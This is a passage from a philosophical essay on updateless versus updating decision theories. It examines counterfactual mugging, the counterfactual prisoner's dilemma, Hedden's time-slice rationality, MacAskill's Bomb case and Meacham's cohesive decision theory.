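| Pay in both cases | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse in both cases | $0 | $0 |

An updating CDT agent that sees heads reasons that Omega's forecast about tails is already settled, and that refusing saves $100 whatever the forecast was. It would reason the same way on tails, so it refuses in both cases and gets nothing. An updateless agent pays in both cases and gets $9,900 after paying. The agent on heads and the agent on tails are in effect playing a prisoner's dilemma with each other.

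In this game the updateless agent comes out $9,900 ahead whether the coin lands heads or tails, so its advantage doesn't depend on weighing one branch against the other. It would be ahead even if the coin were biased or the agent's prior were badly wrong.

People who refuse to pay in Nesov's original game often appeal to the rule that one should consider only branches consistent with what one knows. They argue that since the coin landed tails, what would have happened on heads is irrelevant. If this rule means that an agent should ignore what it would have done in the other branch, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma is a counterexample. In that game, an agent that sees heads is $10,000 richer in its actual branch if it would have paid on tails. An agent that ignores this can't claim that it did the best it could for itself in the real world.

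The argument doesn't rule out a weaker rule, under which an agent values only the outcomes that are still possible but predicts them using every fact it has, including facts about what it would have done otherwise. An updating EDT agent follows this rule. After heads, it treats its own payment as evidence that it would also have paid on tails, and therefore that it will receive $10,000. Paying is the better act if it raises the probability of the reward by more than one percentage point, which it surely does for an agent that reasons in the same way about both sides of a coin.

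The evidence is weaker if the two requests are unequal, say $100 on heads and $200 on tails. An agent that pays in both cases would still get at least $9,800. But an agent that pays the smaller sum can no longer assume that it would have paid the larger one. If it saw no connection between the two choices, it would have to compare whole policies to find a reason to pay.

Even so, an agent can consistently pay in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma and refuse in Nesov's game. It pays in the dilemma for the sake of money it will receive itself, whereas paying in Nesov's game improves nothing in its own branch, however closely its choices on heads and tails are linked. To justify paying in Nesov's game, a defender of UDT must also reject the weaker rule and hold that outcomes the agent knows to be impossible should still count in its decision.

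### Rewriting the agent before the toss

An agent that can alter its own decision procedure doesn't need to buy a device. Before the toss, it can use its current probabilities to compare possible procedures. One that pays on tails has an expected value of 4,950, while its current procedure has an expected value of 0, so it will switch. To avoid repeating this comparison for each new game, it can adopt a general rule of taking the act that belongs to the policy with the highest expected utility under today's probabilities. From then on, it is an updateless agent with today's probabilities as its prior.

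Defenders of UDT take this as a sign that updating fails by its own standard. An updating agent could reply that it should rate a procedure by the expected utility each act will have when the agent acts, and that updating is best by this measure. But this test only restates how the updating agent already chooses, and followers of almost any method could defend their own method the same way.

But the argument has limits. An agent that rewrites itself on Monday, knowing that Sunday's coin landed tails, adopts a prior that gives heads no weight for that coin, so it will pay after Tuesday's toss but still refuse to pay for Sunday's. A CDT agent will change itself even less, because it considers only what the rewriting causes. If Omega made its forecast on Sunday from a scan of the agent, nothing the agent does on Monday can alter that forecast, so a CDT agent sees no benefit in becoming an agent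 that pays, even if the coin hasn't landed yet.

Defenders of updating can accept all this and say that it answers the original objection. A sophisticated updating agent knows that it will be tempted to refuse, so it signs a contract, buys the device or rewrites itself beforehand, and ends up with most or all of the 4,950. On this view, it is no more irrational than someone who sets an alarm because they know they won't want to get up.

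The reply works only if the agent has time to prepare, and in Nesov's own version it has none. Binding itself after tails would cost it $100 and gain it nothing. The sophisticated chooser therefore refuses, as the naive one does, unless it had already adopted a rule general enough to cover games it had never heard of.

But the charge of inconsistency is also weaker here. This agent never preferred the policy of paying, so it isn't abandoning a plan, and it has spent nothing to protect itself from its own later choice. It is only acting against a plan it would have made if it had known about the game in time. To show that the agent should pay, a defender of UDT must explain why a plan it never made should bind it now.

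## The case for judging each choice by what is known when it is made

One answer is that nothing binds it, because what an agent should do depends only on what it knows and wants when it acts. Even a plan that the agent did make has no authority over its later choices. Hedden defends a theory of this kind in *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015). A *time-slice* is a person at a single moment, and Hedden thinks that, when we judge rationality, two time-slices of one person are related in much the same way as two different people.

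Hedden compares a physicist called Frank, who changes his interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without learning anything new, with a conference of physicists who hold equally varied views. Frank seems irrational and the conference doesn't. Hedden suggests that the physicists may disagree because they have different evidence, and that if they all had the same evidence, as Frank has all day, they would have to agree too. If so, the comparison needn't mean that people are required to agree with themselves in a way that they aren't required to agree with others.

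In one of his arguments, Hedden imagines a machine that scans a woman in New York, vaporises her and builds exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers dispute whether either duplicate is the same person as the original, but her evidence alone is enough to work out what the woman in Los Angeles should believe. Hedden also argues that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly from one's own perspective, and that this perspective consists of one's present state of mind.

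### Earlier and later selves as separate choosers

Hedden has to answer a well-known argument that people who break the rules for changing their beliefs will accept a series of bets that together are certain to lose money. Suppose someone gives E a probability of 0.5, and gives H a probability of 0.75 if E is true. But if she learns E, she will give H only 0.65, which violates conditionalisation. A bookie offers her two bets now and a third if she learns E. Each bet is exactly fair by her probabilities when it is offered, so an extra cent is enough to make her accept it.

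| Bet | E false | E and H true | E true, H false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1, offered now | $0 | $25 | −$75 |
| Bet 2, offered now | −$5 | $5 | $5 |
| Bet 3, offered after she learns E | – | −$35 | $65 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

Hedden compares her earlier and later selves to the players in a prisoner's dilemma. If E is true, each self prefers to accept its own bets whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither had accepted. He thinks this doesn't make either self irrational, just as two prisoners who both defect aren't irrational. In his view, "ought" applies to single decisions, because nobody can perform a whole sequence of acts at one moment.

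Defenders of updating often use such bets to argue for conditionalisation, and they lose that argument if they accept this reply. Hedden supports updating in another way. He thinks there is one rational prior, and that a person's probabilities at any time should be that prior conditionalised on all the evidence they have then. As long as evidence only accumulates, this gives the same results as ordinary conditionalisation, so his agent would be just as certain of tails after Omega's toss.

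In an online essay, DiGiovanni uses Hedden's view against UDT. He says that your earlier and later selves mostly share their values but have different evidence, and that neither has a privileged standpoint that the other must adopt. Their choices may together produce a loss, but on this view neither self controlled the whole sequence.

This lets the updating agent defend buying the device that makes it pay Omega. Two partners in a firm may want the same profits but have read different reports, and one may pay a lawyer to restrict what the other can do. The fee is a waste they could have avoided by trusting each other, but it doesn't show that either partner reasons badly. The strength of this defense depends on whether a person's successive selves are as separate as partners.

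### Intending and binding

DiGiovanni thinks your earlier self should bind your later self to a profitable act if it can, and that it doesn't need UDT to see why. But he distinguishes binding from merely intending. If you intend, before you see the transparent boxes, to leave the $1,000 behind, your later self still has to decide whether to do so. Your intention doesn't oblige your later self to comply, just as your support for a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it.

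DiGiovanni argues that you assume the point in dispute if you are confident that your later self will leave the $1,000 because it will recognise that this is rational. By then, your later self will know that the million is in the box and will gain nothing by leaving the $1,000.

Someone could object that there is always a gap between forming an intention and acting on it, so if intentions had no authority, nobody could do anything. DiGiovanni answers that in most cases, either you learn nothing relevant during the gap or the intention itself settles what you do. With the transparent boxes, however, you do learn something relevant, and you still have a decision to make.

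When people get their later selves to go to the gym or keep a secret, DiGiovanni thinks, the later self has its own reasons to comply. Once you have made the effort to set out, going home may feel worse than exercising, and your conscience makes it unpleasant to betray a friend. He finds it hard to imagine working himself up enough to feel worse about taking both boxes than about leaving the $1,000. He worries that people overrate the power of their intentions and give up money without getting the benefits of a real commitment. That worry is weaker in the textbook case, where the predictor forecasts the act itself. If she is right 99 times in 100, most people who leave the $1,000 will find the million, even without a real commitment.

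DiGiovanni quotes Joe Carlsmith's question about Parfit's hitchhiker. In the desert, she would gladly rig a bomb to blow off her arm if she later refused to pay the driver, so why not skip the bomb and just pay? DiGiovanni replies with another story. Your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, finds you safe in town with the driver, who is too frail to harm anyone and demands that she burn $5. In this case, DiGiovanni argues, nobody would ask why she doesn't just burn the money.

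The comparison leaves out the driver's forecast. He rescued the hitchhiker because of what he expected her to do, and her mother's readiness to burn money did not affect his decision. If he had rescued her because he expected her mother to burn $5, the mother's choice would be as hard as the original one.

### Whose viewpoint makes a policy the best one?

A defender of UDT may say that your later self is choosing a policy, not just an act, and that leaving the $1,000 is the policy that makes the most money. DiGiovanni answers that it makes the most money only when judged by the prior, the viewpoint of someone who doesn't know what the box contains, whereas your later self does know. Calling the policy "best" without adding "by the prior" therefore begs the question in favour of UDT.

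In comments on the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), Abram Demski explains that UDT gets the most utility in the sense that it has the highest expected value by its own prior. MacAskill finds this standard absurd. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches, but have since tasted both kinds and found that you prefer hummus. Avocado has the higher expected utility by your prior, he says, yet you should obviously choose hummus. Demski replies that the policy of choosing whichever sandwich you turn out to like does better by the prior than always choosing avocado. He is right, since no predictor is involved and an updateless agent would order the hummus. But his reply shows only that the standard is coherent, not why your later self should accept it.

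DiGiovanni's position also needs a further premise. Time-slice rationality, Hedden's view that only your present state of mind matters, removes the argument that updating agents are inconsistent over time. But an updateless agent also decides using what it knows at the moment of choice, which includes its prior, its possible policies and the observation it has just made. Hedden's view therefore doesn't settle whether you should now weight outcomes by the prior or the posterior. To rule out UDT, DiGiovanni must add that outcomes you know to be impossible should have no weight. That premise is plausible, but it doesn't follow from treating your earlier self as another person.

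DiGiovanni accepts that your earlier self might benefit from convincing you that UDT is true, since a false belief can be useful. But this reason fails if no earlier self existed to benefit. Some people use updatelessness to defend views about what to infer from one's own existence, although nobody existed beforehand who could have wanted to adopt the policy. Nesov's agent existed before the toss, but it hadn't heard of the game and had no reason to convince itself of anything.

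### Norms that run across time

Many philosophers think that Hedden breaks a person into pieces too small to count as an agent. *Reasons without Persons*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, illustrates the opposing view with a student working towards a degree, who has to choose a subject and then take the right courses for several years. This seems to require a stable plan. Snedegar's *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that at least one norm applies across time, the norm of filling in the details of one's partial plans.

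But a lasting purpose doesn't give Nesov's agent a reason to pay. The student sticks to her plan because she will benefit from the degree, and if the university closed she could sensibly stop. Filling in the details of a plan is also different from carrying it out after learning that it won't bring any benefit.

Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, challenges Hedden on belief. Suppose you spend a week building an exact copy of your brain in a vat, and on Friday you switch it on. It has the same experiences and apparent memories as you. On Monday you were confident you weren't a brain in a vat. On Friday, if your beliefs have to match your present evidence, it seems you should think it about equally likely that you are the ordinary person or the copy. Schwarz says you should stay confident, because you knew all along that the copy was coming and so have learned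 nothing that should change your mind.

He thinks that giving up your confidence would have other bad results. Your beliefs would predictably become less accurate, since you would start to doubt that you had ever been a child. You could also make trades that are certain to lose money. Suppose you are copying your whole body and its surroundings. On Monday you pay 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if you once went to school. On Saturday, no longer sure that you did, you sell it back for 60 cents. You could even manipulate your beliefs. If you feared that a lump in your neck was cancer, you could have someone make 100 copies of you with harmless lumps, and then become confident that you were one of the copies.

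Schwarz has a case that remains a problem even if your real memories give you different evidence from a copy's false ones. A coin has a 99 per cent chance of landing heads. On heads, a machine splits your friend Pedro into 99 copies and leaves you as one person. On tails, it does the reverse. Either way, the hundred people wake up in separate, identical rooms. You fall asleep 99 per cent confident of heads, and you wake up knowing only that you aren't a Pedro. If you consider just this evidence, and treat each room as equally likely to be yours, heads gets a weight of 0.99 × 0.01 and tails gets 0.01 × 0.99. Your confidence in heads would fall to 50 per cent, although you have forgotten nothing and expected to wake up in just such a room.

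Schwarz takes these cases to show that some norms govern how beliefs should change. These norms apply even if your later self can't remember its old beliefs, because they don't tell it to look those beliefs up and revise them. Podgorski's *A Reply to the Synchronist* (2016) also defends norms on processes against Hedden. Schwarz adds that if we joined one-second segments from the lives of many rational people, we wouldn't recognise the result as an agent. Hedden could accept some norms on processes such as reasoning if they derived from norms that apply at single moments, but Schwarz doubts that anyone could derive them all this way.

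Even if Schwarz is right that rationality makes demands across time, his norms don't favour UDT. They require an agent to keep the information it has and revise its beliefs only on relevant news, which an updating agent does when the coin lands tails. His argument about the ticket also depends on a loss that the agent knows is certain and could avoid, whereas an agent that refuses to pay Omega loses nothing.

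Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, asks why there seem to be norms across time if Hedden is right that there are none. He compares two game shows. In the first, box A holds a skiing holiday and box B a beach holiday. You slightly prefer the beach, so you put a $50 voucher in box B, but then you change your mind and take box A, leaving the voucher behind. In the second, a die roll makes your preferred holiday five times as likely to be in box B, so you put the voucher there, but the holiday turns out to be in box A, and you take that box.

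Either way you would have been $50 better off if you had put the voucher in box A, but only the change of mind seems irrational. Doody explains this by saying that people want to be able to tell flattering and believable stories about themselves, since others prefer partners who are predictable and don't lose bets. You could have hidden your change of mind by taking box B, but after the unlucky roll you couldn't have hidden anything, since everyone knows what the die was likely to do. He thinks we blame people for failing to hide something unflattering when they could have.

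On this account, people would think worse of someone who announced that they would pay Omega and then refused than of someone who had never heard of the game, and they probably do. But Doody's explanation doesn't fit Schwarz's cases well. A person who starts to doubt that they had a childhood has lost accurate beliefs, and that is a loss even if nobody ever hears about it. So Doody's explanation is more useful to someone who denies that there are norms across time for action than to someone who denies that there are such norms for belief.

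### A bomb in the left-hand box

In Nesov's game the updateless agent loses only $100. The loss is far greater in Bomb, MacAskill's case against FDT. You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free but contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will slowly burn to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take Right. If she had predicted Left, she would have put no bomb in it. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases, and she has left a note explaining all this. You are the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

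MacAskill says you should obviously pay the $100. But an FDT agent takes Left, because agents who would take Left almost never find a bomb there and so save $100. MacAskill thinks this choice violates *Guaranteed Payoffs*, the basic principle that an agent who is certain what each act will lead to should choose the act with the best result.

As with the transparent boxes, the best policy depends on whether the predictor forecast what you would do on seeing a bomb or on finding Left empty. Let D be the dollar loss you would consider as bad as burning to death. The table gives the policy value of three policies for each forecast.

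| If Left holds a bomb | If Left is empty | She forecasts your choice on seeing a bomb | She forecasts your choice on finding Left empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Take Left | −D × 10⁻²⁴ | −D × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Take Right | Take Left | About −100 | −10⁻²² |
| Take Right | Take Right | −100 | −100 |

If she asked what you would do on seeing a bomb, always taking Left is the best policy unless D is above about 10²⁶. For someone who rates death as equal to losing $10 million, that policy has an expected cost of 10⁻¹⁷ dollars. Someone who would give up any amount of money to avoid burning to death would take Right even under UDT. But this is a weak defense of the theory, since for any finite D MacAskill could make the predictor accurate enough that an updateless agent would take Left.

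### Schwarz's objections to functional decision theory

Schwarz reaches a similar verdict in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which he based on his referee report for a journal that rejected Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. Suppose that a blackmailer could ruin you but will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you will never face such a demand again. Under FDT you refuse, because people who would refuse rarely receive such demands. Schwarz calls this insane because you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

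A reader correctly objected that FDT agents would pay if the demand were small enough and the blackmailer made enough mistakes. Suppose that the demand is $1, that ruin would cost you $100,000, and that the blackmailer misjudges a fraction e of both the people who would pay and those who would refuse. People who would refuse then lose 100,000e dollars on average, and people who would pay lose 1 − e dollars, so refusing is better only if he misjudges fewer than one person in 100,001. Schwarz accepts the general point, but replies that a blackmailer could be that reliable and that he himself would still pay.

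Another reader's example, which Schwarz helped to fill in, recasts the transparent-box problem without the million dollars. Alice gives Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday, but can't make him pay. She convinces him that on Monday she worked out that FDT would have him return the $9, and was so amused that she gave him $20 instead of $10. Under FDT, Fred compares the $11 he keeps if he returns the $9 with the $10 he would have received if FDT had told him to refuse, so he hands over the $9 even though he already has the $20.

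Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents do better than others. Schwarz answers that this depends on which agents we compare. Among people facing a blackmailer, those who pay do much better than those who refuse. Refusers do better only if we also count people who never receive a demand. He thinks it is fairer to compare how agents do across many problems, regardless of how they came to face them. By that test, he says, selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents, though he admits he can't prove his test is the right one.

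He also thinks an agent can get the benefits of refusing in another way. A proud agent who would rather bring the blackmailer down than submit to him will refuse while maximising expected utility in the usual way, and blackmailers will leave him alone too. This may well be how people came to resist threats. But it changes what the agent wants, so it leaves open what an agent that cares only about money should do.

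In another example, you know that having children would make your life miserable, and you have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT told people in your position not to have children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather live miserably than not at all. Schwarz argues that FDT therefore tells you to have children, although nothing you do now could stop you from having been born. A reader replied that your father can't have faced the same choice, because his existence didn't depend on it in the same way. Schwarz answered that you only need reason to believe that he did. It is hard to say who is right because FDT has no agreed account of what would follow if its output were different, so Bomb is the clearer objection.

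### Whether rarity answers the objection

Demski, replying to MacAskill, compares the agent who finds the bomb with a gambler who has lost a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour. The gambler can't complain that the bet was foolish just because he now knows how the dice fell. Likewise, Demski says, a policy of taking Left gave the agent overwhelmingly good odds of saving $100 without harm.

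This is a good defence of the policy, but the gambler has nothing left to decide, whereas the agent hasn't taken a box yet and can still save her life for $100. She is more like a gambler who can still withdraw his stake after seeing the dice. Demski can reply that if she were the kind of agent who pays the $100, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would never have had such good odds. That explains why she would have wanted to be an agent who takes Left, but not what she would gain by taking Left now.

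Another reader pointed out that someone who would take Left but finds a bomb there should suspect that she has been misinformed about the predictor, since this would almost never happen if the stated error rate were correct. Suppose her prior had included a one-in-a-billion chance that the predictor guesses at random. A policy of taking Left would then have about a 1 in 2 billion chance of killing her, and it would be worthwhile only if she rated death as less bad than losing $200 billion. Some of our reluctance to take Left may therefore come from doubting an error rate that nobody could verify. But MacAskill stipulates the error rate, so a defender of FDT has to say what the agent should do if it is correct.

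Other defenders say that the case is underdescribed. MacAskill's predictor runs a simulation of you, but he doesn't say what the simulation sees. If it sees an empty Left box, the last column of the table applies, and an updateless agent that finds a bomb takes Right, as MacAskill recommends. The criticism is fair, but his wording is easy to fix. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) stipulates that Omega predicted what you would do on seeing a bomb in Left, and FDT then recommends taking Left. This version also meets Demski's requirement that any decision problem specify how agents come to face it.

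*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) emphasises that the agent's choice and the prediction both depend on the same decision procedure. But someone who takes Right can accept this and agree that there would almost certainly have been no bomb if she had been going to take Left, while still pointing out that there is one.

Bomb raises two complaints that need different answers. One is that taking Left is terrible for the agent. A reasonable answer is that this outcome is very rare. People accept a small risk of death for a small benefit whenever they drive to a shop to save money, and the risk here is far smaller. If we replaced the bomb with a $200 fine, this complaint would almost disappear.

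The other complaint would remain, because UDT would still recommend Left to an agent who knows that Left costs $200 and Right costs $100. She can follow that recommendation, since she knows her prior and can work out the best policy, but she has no reason to follow it that doesn't depend on possibilities she has already ruled out. In that sense, the theory seems unable to guide someone who already knows the outcome of each act. The same complaint applies to paying Omega after tails, however small the payment, and it can't be dismissed there on the grounds that the case is rare, because the coin lands tails half the time.

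## Whether acts, policies or agents are being judged

The complaint that UDT can't guide someone who already knows the outcome of each act assumes that a decision theory is meant to guide acts. MacAskill suspects that UDT's defenders are answering a different question. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he argues that CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares mostly seem to be asking which method of deciding an agent would do best to have. If so, each side could be right about its own question.

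### Separate verdicts on acts and dispositions

Moral philosophers evaluate characters, motives and rules as well as acts. They also distinguish the standard that makes an act right from the method a person should use to decide. In MacAskill's chess illustration, the winner is whoever delivers checkmate, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will lose to one who follows rules of thumb, such as keeping the queen back early in the game.

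MacAskill proposes that the right act, disposition or rule is the one with the highest expected utility, and that the same test applies to anything else we might evaluate. Thornley describes the moral version of this view, on which a set of motives is right for a person if no other set has a higher expected value. MacAskill favours a causal version, which he calls Global CDT. In a prisoner's dilemma, he thinks defecting can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. Being cooperative benefits you if other people can tell what you are like, or if it brings you more chances to cooperate. Likewise, Parfit's hitchhiker would be right to keep her money once she is in town, but in the desert she should want to be someone who pays.

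This lets defenders of updating keep their verdict on every act, including the choice in Bomb, while granting that it can be good to be an agent that pays. MacAskill also praises defenders of UDT for asking what sort of agent to become, which academic decision theorists seldom discuss. But they have to give up the claim, made in the subtitle of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, that FDT is a new theory of instrumental rationality.

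*What makes a theory of intelligence useful* makes a similar distinction between three theories. Action theory is about the best act, policy theory is about the best policy when the environment may read it, and agent theory is about the best way to build a physical agent with limited computing power.

Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be strange if you would hide the correct theory of rationality from your daughter in case she did worse by following it. MacAskill replies that the best theory for her to follow depends on the world she lives in. If people burned FDT agents at the stake, you would want her to follow anything else. In any case, she couldn't do the calculations that FDT, CDT or EDT requires at every moment, so she would do best with rules of thumb. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026) adds that the daughter argument assumes that a beneficial disposition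 must also be rational, which is what the other side denies.

MacAskill's proposal works well for the hitchhiker because she can think about her disposition while she is in the desert. It helps less with Nesov's agent, which first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails. Evaluating dispositions, like selecting policies, makes no difference there unless the agent also uses the probabilities it had before the toss. The two sides therefore disagree about which probabilities to use, even when they evaluate the same thing.

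### Demski's objection to the division

Demski rejects the division of labour because he thinks it rests on a poor definition of a decision problem. In his comments on MacAskill's *Critique*, he says that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a well-specified way for agents to get into it. In a later essay, he develops this into a contrast between giving advice and designing agents.

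An adviser meets someone who already has certain probabilities, utilities and available acts, a combination Demski calls a *decision-point*. A designer builds a *decision procedure*, which takes any decision-point and returns an act, and then sees how well it performs. For the designer, a decision problem is a function that takes a decision procedure and returns an outcome, which may depend partly on chance. The function can run the procedure several times.

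Dai's program for Nesov's game is already close to such a function. In the designer's version, if the coin lands heads, Omega makes its forecast by running the procedure on the decision point that the agent would have faced after tails. An adviser who meets the agent after tails sees only that decision point, but the designer's problem includes both outcomes of the coin toss.

Demski defends the designer's definition by arguing that some problems have a defect that an adviser wouldn't notice. In the smoking lesion problem, which resembles the earlier case of the gum-chewers, a lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless and pleasant. Suppose half the population has the lesion, and 90 per cent of people with it smoke, compared with 10 per cent of people without it. A smoker then has a 90 per cent chance of having the lesion.

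A CDT agent smokes, because smoking doesn't cause cancer. But in a population of CDT agents, everyone smokes, with or without the lesion, so a smoker's chance of having it is only 50 per cent. A CDT agent that knows how it decides can't believe that the 90 per cent figure applies to itself. If an agent does believe this, its probabilities may be coherent, but they are wrong. Demski thinks it unfair to misdescribe a problem to an agent and then criticise its choice.

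### Two ways for a problem to be calibrated

He considers two conditions that would rule out such misdescriptions. *Observation calibration* requires an agent's probabilities after each observation to match the problem's true probabilities, given that what it observed is true. *Subjective-state calibration* requires a set of beliefs to match how things really are across all the occasions on which the procedure runs with those beliefs.

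Nesov's game meets the first condition. Given that the coin landed tails, the true probability of tails is 1, so the agent is right to be certain of it. The smoking lesion problem doesn't meet the condition for a CDT agent, because the agent gives the lesion a probability of 0.9 when the true probability among agents like it is 0.5.

But Nesov's game, as written above, fails the second condition. After every toss, the procedure runs with a firm belief that the coin landed tails, but half the tosses land heads. To meet the condition, the agent would have to believe only that the coin *seems* to have landed tails, and allow that the agent itself might be part of Omega's forecast. Those beliefs could give even an updating agent a reason to pay.

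If we require only observation calibration, UDT is optimal for any given problem. Suppose we rank procedures by their average results on the problem. A procedure can affect those results only through its policy, which is the set of acts it returns after each observation. An updateless agent whose prior matches the problem's true probabilities picks the policy with the highest average result, so no other procedure can beat it.

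The argument is sound, but its conclusion depends mostly on ranking procedures by their average over the whole problem. An adviser who meets the agent after tails has no obvious reason to care about that average. Demski also admits that subjective-state calibration is more favorable to updating, and that he might come to think the two conditions can express the same problems.

### Why no single procedure is best for every problem

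Demski also acknowledges that although UDT can supply a best procedure for each observation-calibrated problem, no single procedure is best for all of them. A decision-point contains the agent's current probabilities but not its prior, and the best act may depend on the prior.

For example, Nesov's game uses a fair coin, while the coin in the earlier version lands heads only once in 200 tosses. The better policy is to pay if the coin is fair and to refuse if it is biased. Suppose that after tails the agent has no record of how the coin was weighted. Its decision-point is then the same in both games, with tails certain and a choice between paying and refusing. A procedure that uses only the decision-point must return the same act in both games, so it does badly in one of them.

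Unlike UDT, CDT and EDT don't need a separate prior, although CDT does need information about causes. Demski thinks this is a small disadvantage for UDT if we already assume that agents have priors, as Bayesians often do. The disadvantage is larger if the agent may later use concepts that its prior didn't include. One remedy is to include the prior in the decision-point alongside the posterior. This would also allow the compromise that *LessWrong's Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes, where some of the prior's probabilities can change without full updating.

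The philosopher David Lewis would have objected to requiring calibration. He argued that decision theory should also apply to partly rational agents, including those that don't know themselves well. Demski answers that a designer wouldn't build in a flaw on purpose. Both positions make sense, since people with false beliefs need advice and designers don't want to give their agents false beliefs. This supports MacAskill's division. The dispute about calibration doesn't settle Nesov's case, because the agent is right that the coin landed tails.

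Demski's remaining argument, which doesn't depend on taking the designer's side, is that good advice shouldn't make an agent's decisions work against one another. He thinks an agent is a collection of decisions that share a purpose, much as an animal's organs do. A policy fails one test for such conflict if another policy would be better from the standpoint of at least one decision-point and no worse from any other. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, refusing to pay in both cases fails this test, because paying in both would leave the agent better off however the coin lands.

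Refusing in Nesov's original game passes the test, because paying would make the agent worse off on tails. Demski suggests that an agent may reasonably refuse there if it wants utility in the real world, whichever world that turns out to be. He hasn't fully worked out this idea, but if it is right, an agent can have a single purpose over time without being updateless in every case.

### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

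An academic proposal, Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), comes even closer to UDT and does not separate the right act from the best policy. Meacham holds that an agent could decide by doing what it would have bound itself to do, even if it never had the chance to bind itself. A draft of the paper dates from May 2009, the year of Dai's first post on UDT.

Meacham begins with a puzzle by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne that involves no predictor or surprising news. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces: the first is half the apple, the next a quarter, and so on. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. Eating a piece gives her utility equal to its size, but if she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units.

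Taking one more piece makes no difference to whether Eve takes infinitely many, whatever she does about the others. So she should take each piece. But if she takes them all, she gains 1 from the apple and loses 10 by being expelled from Eden, which leaves her with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after the first hundred pieces, she would get almost the whole apple and stay in Eden.

Arntzenius and his colleagues blame Eve's inability to bind herself, not the theory she follows. Meacham thinks this excuse fails because it amounts to saying that she would have been fine in a different situation. It would be a good excuse if no decision rule could help an agent that can't bind itself, but some can.

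His own example is *cohesive decision theory*. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem, which he defines by the agent's current probabilities, utilities and available acts. The value of a strategy CS is

CoEU(CS) = Σ_w ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

Here iu(w) is the agent's initial utility for a possible world w, and ic(w : CS) is its initial probability for w on the supposition that it follows CS. The agent finds a strategy with the highest value and does what that strategy prescribes in its present situation. In a causal version, the agent supposes what following the strategy would bring about, while in an evidential version it conditionalises on following the strategy.

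The agent imagines the binding from the standpoint of its initial probabilities, not from an earlier moment when it made a plan. Meacham finds it arbitrary to use the probabilities a person actually had first. He prefers *ur-priors*, the probabilities the agent ought to have with no evidence, and also mentions those an ideal subject in the agent's situation would start with. Nesov's agent therefore doesn't need to have heard of the game before the toss. If its initial probabilities made heads and tails equally likely, it pays on the evidential version.

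This is very close to the later form of Dai's rule, UDT1.1, which also compares complete mappings by a fixed prior and uses the present situation only to look up an act. The two differ mainly in what they think a choice can affect. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes her forecast before the agent is born. A causal cohesive agent takes both boxes, because no strategy it could have bound itself to would have influenced her. Dai's algorithm takes one box if her forecast depends on the algorithm's output, since it counts logical consequences as well as physical ones. An evidential cohesive agent also takes one box, because following that strategy is evidence of a favourable forecast.

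Readers often asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial probabilities instead of its current ones. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current probabilities, the question already assumes the standard theory, and that the choice between the theories should depend on which gives more plausible recommendations. This is a fair answer, but it means the Bomb case can count heavily against his theory. He doesn't claim that his theory is better overall.

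He admits that cohesive decision theory has another awkward result. An alcoholic likes the company at her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Suppose an evening there is worth 10 if she stays sober and −50 if she drinks, staying at home is worth 0, and she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that she will drink. Going has an expected value of −38, so she should stay at home. But under cohesive decision theory she goes, because the strategy of going and staying sober is worth 10. UDT1.1 similarly values each mapping as if the agent will carry it out, so an agent that can't rely on itself to do so needs a more cautious decision rule.

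Some moral philosophers face the same choice between judging acts and judging rules. Rule consequentialists answer "What if everybody did that?" by evaluating rules instead of acts. *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* proposes to keep evaluating acts but change the decision theory used to choose them, as Meacham does.

### Updatelessness as advice about commitments

You can accept UDT's recommendations without calling every resulting act rational. On the commitment reading, decision theory covers which acts are rational, and UDT is advice about what to commit to beforehand. For example, almost everyone agrees that if a blackmailer threatens only people he expects to pay, you should commit to refusing if you can. You could make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to, instead of a new one for each such case. This reading fits Demski and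 Garrabrant's description of UDT as doing what one's earlier self would have committed to.

A hitchhiker who has made the general commitment can admit that she would be $1,000 richer if she kept her money, and pay anyway. Someone who takes the bomb can call that a terrible act that follows from a good commitment. This seems to describe their positions more naturally than insisting that each act is best for them at the time.

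The commitment has to be psychologically possible, though. Its supporters compare it to telling yourself to get up early and then doing so, but being able to do that doesn't prove that you could keep a commitment to burn to death. A reader of *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* noticed another problem with arguments that an agent should adopt FDT because it has no other way to bind itself. If a CDT agent can make itself honest by deciding to follow FDT, it can already bind itself, so it is unclear why it couldn't simply bind itself to being honest.

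If Nesov's agent made a general commitment before the coin toss, that commitment explains why it pays, even though it had never heard of the game. The hardest test is an agent that never had a chance to commit.

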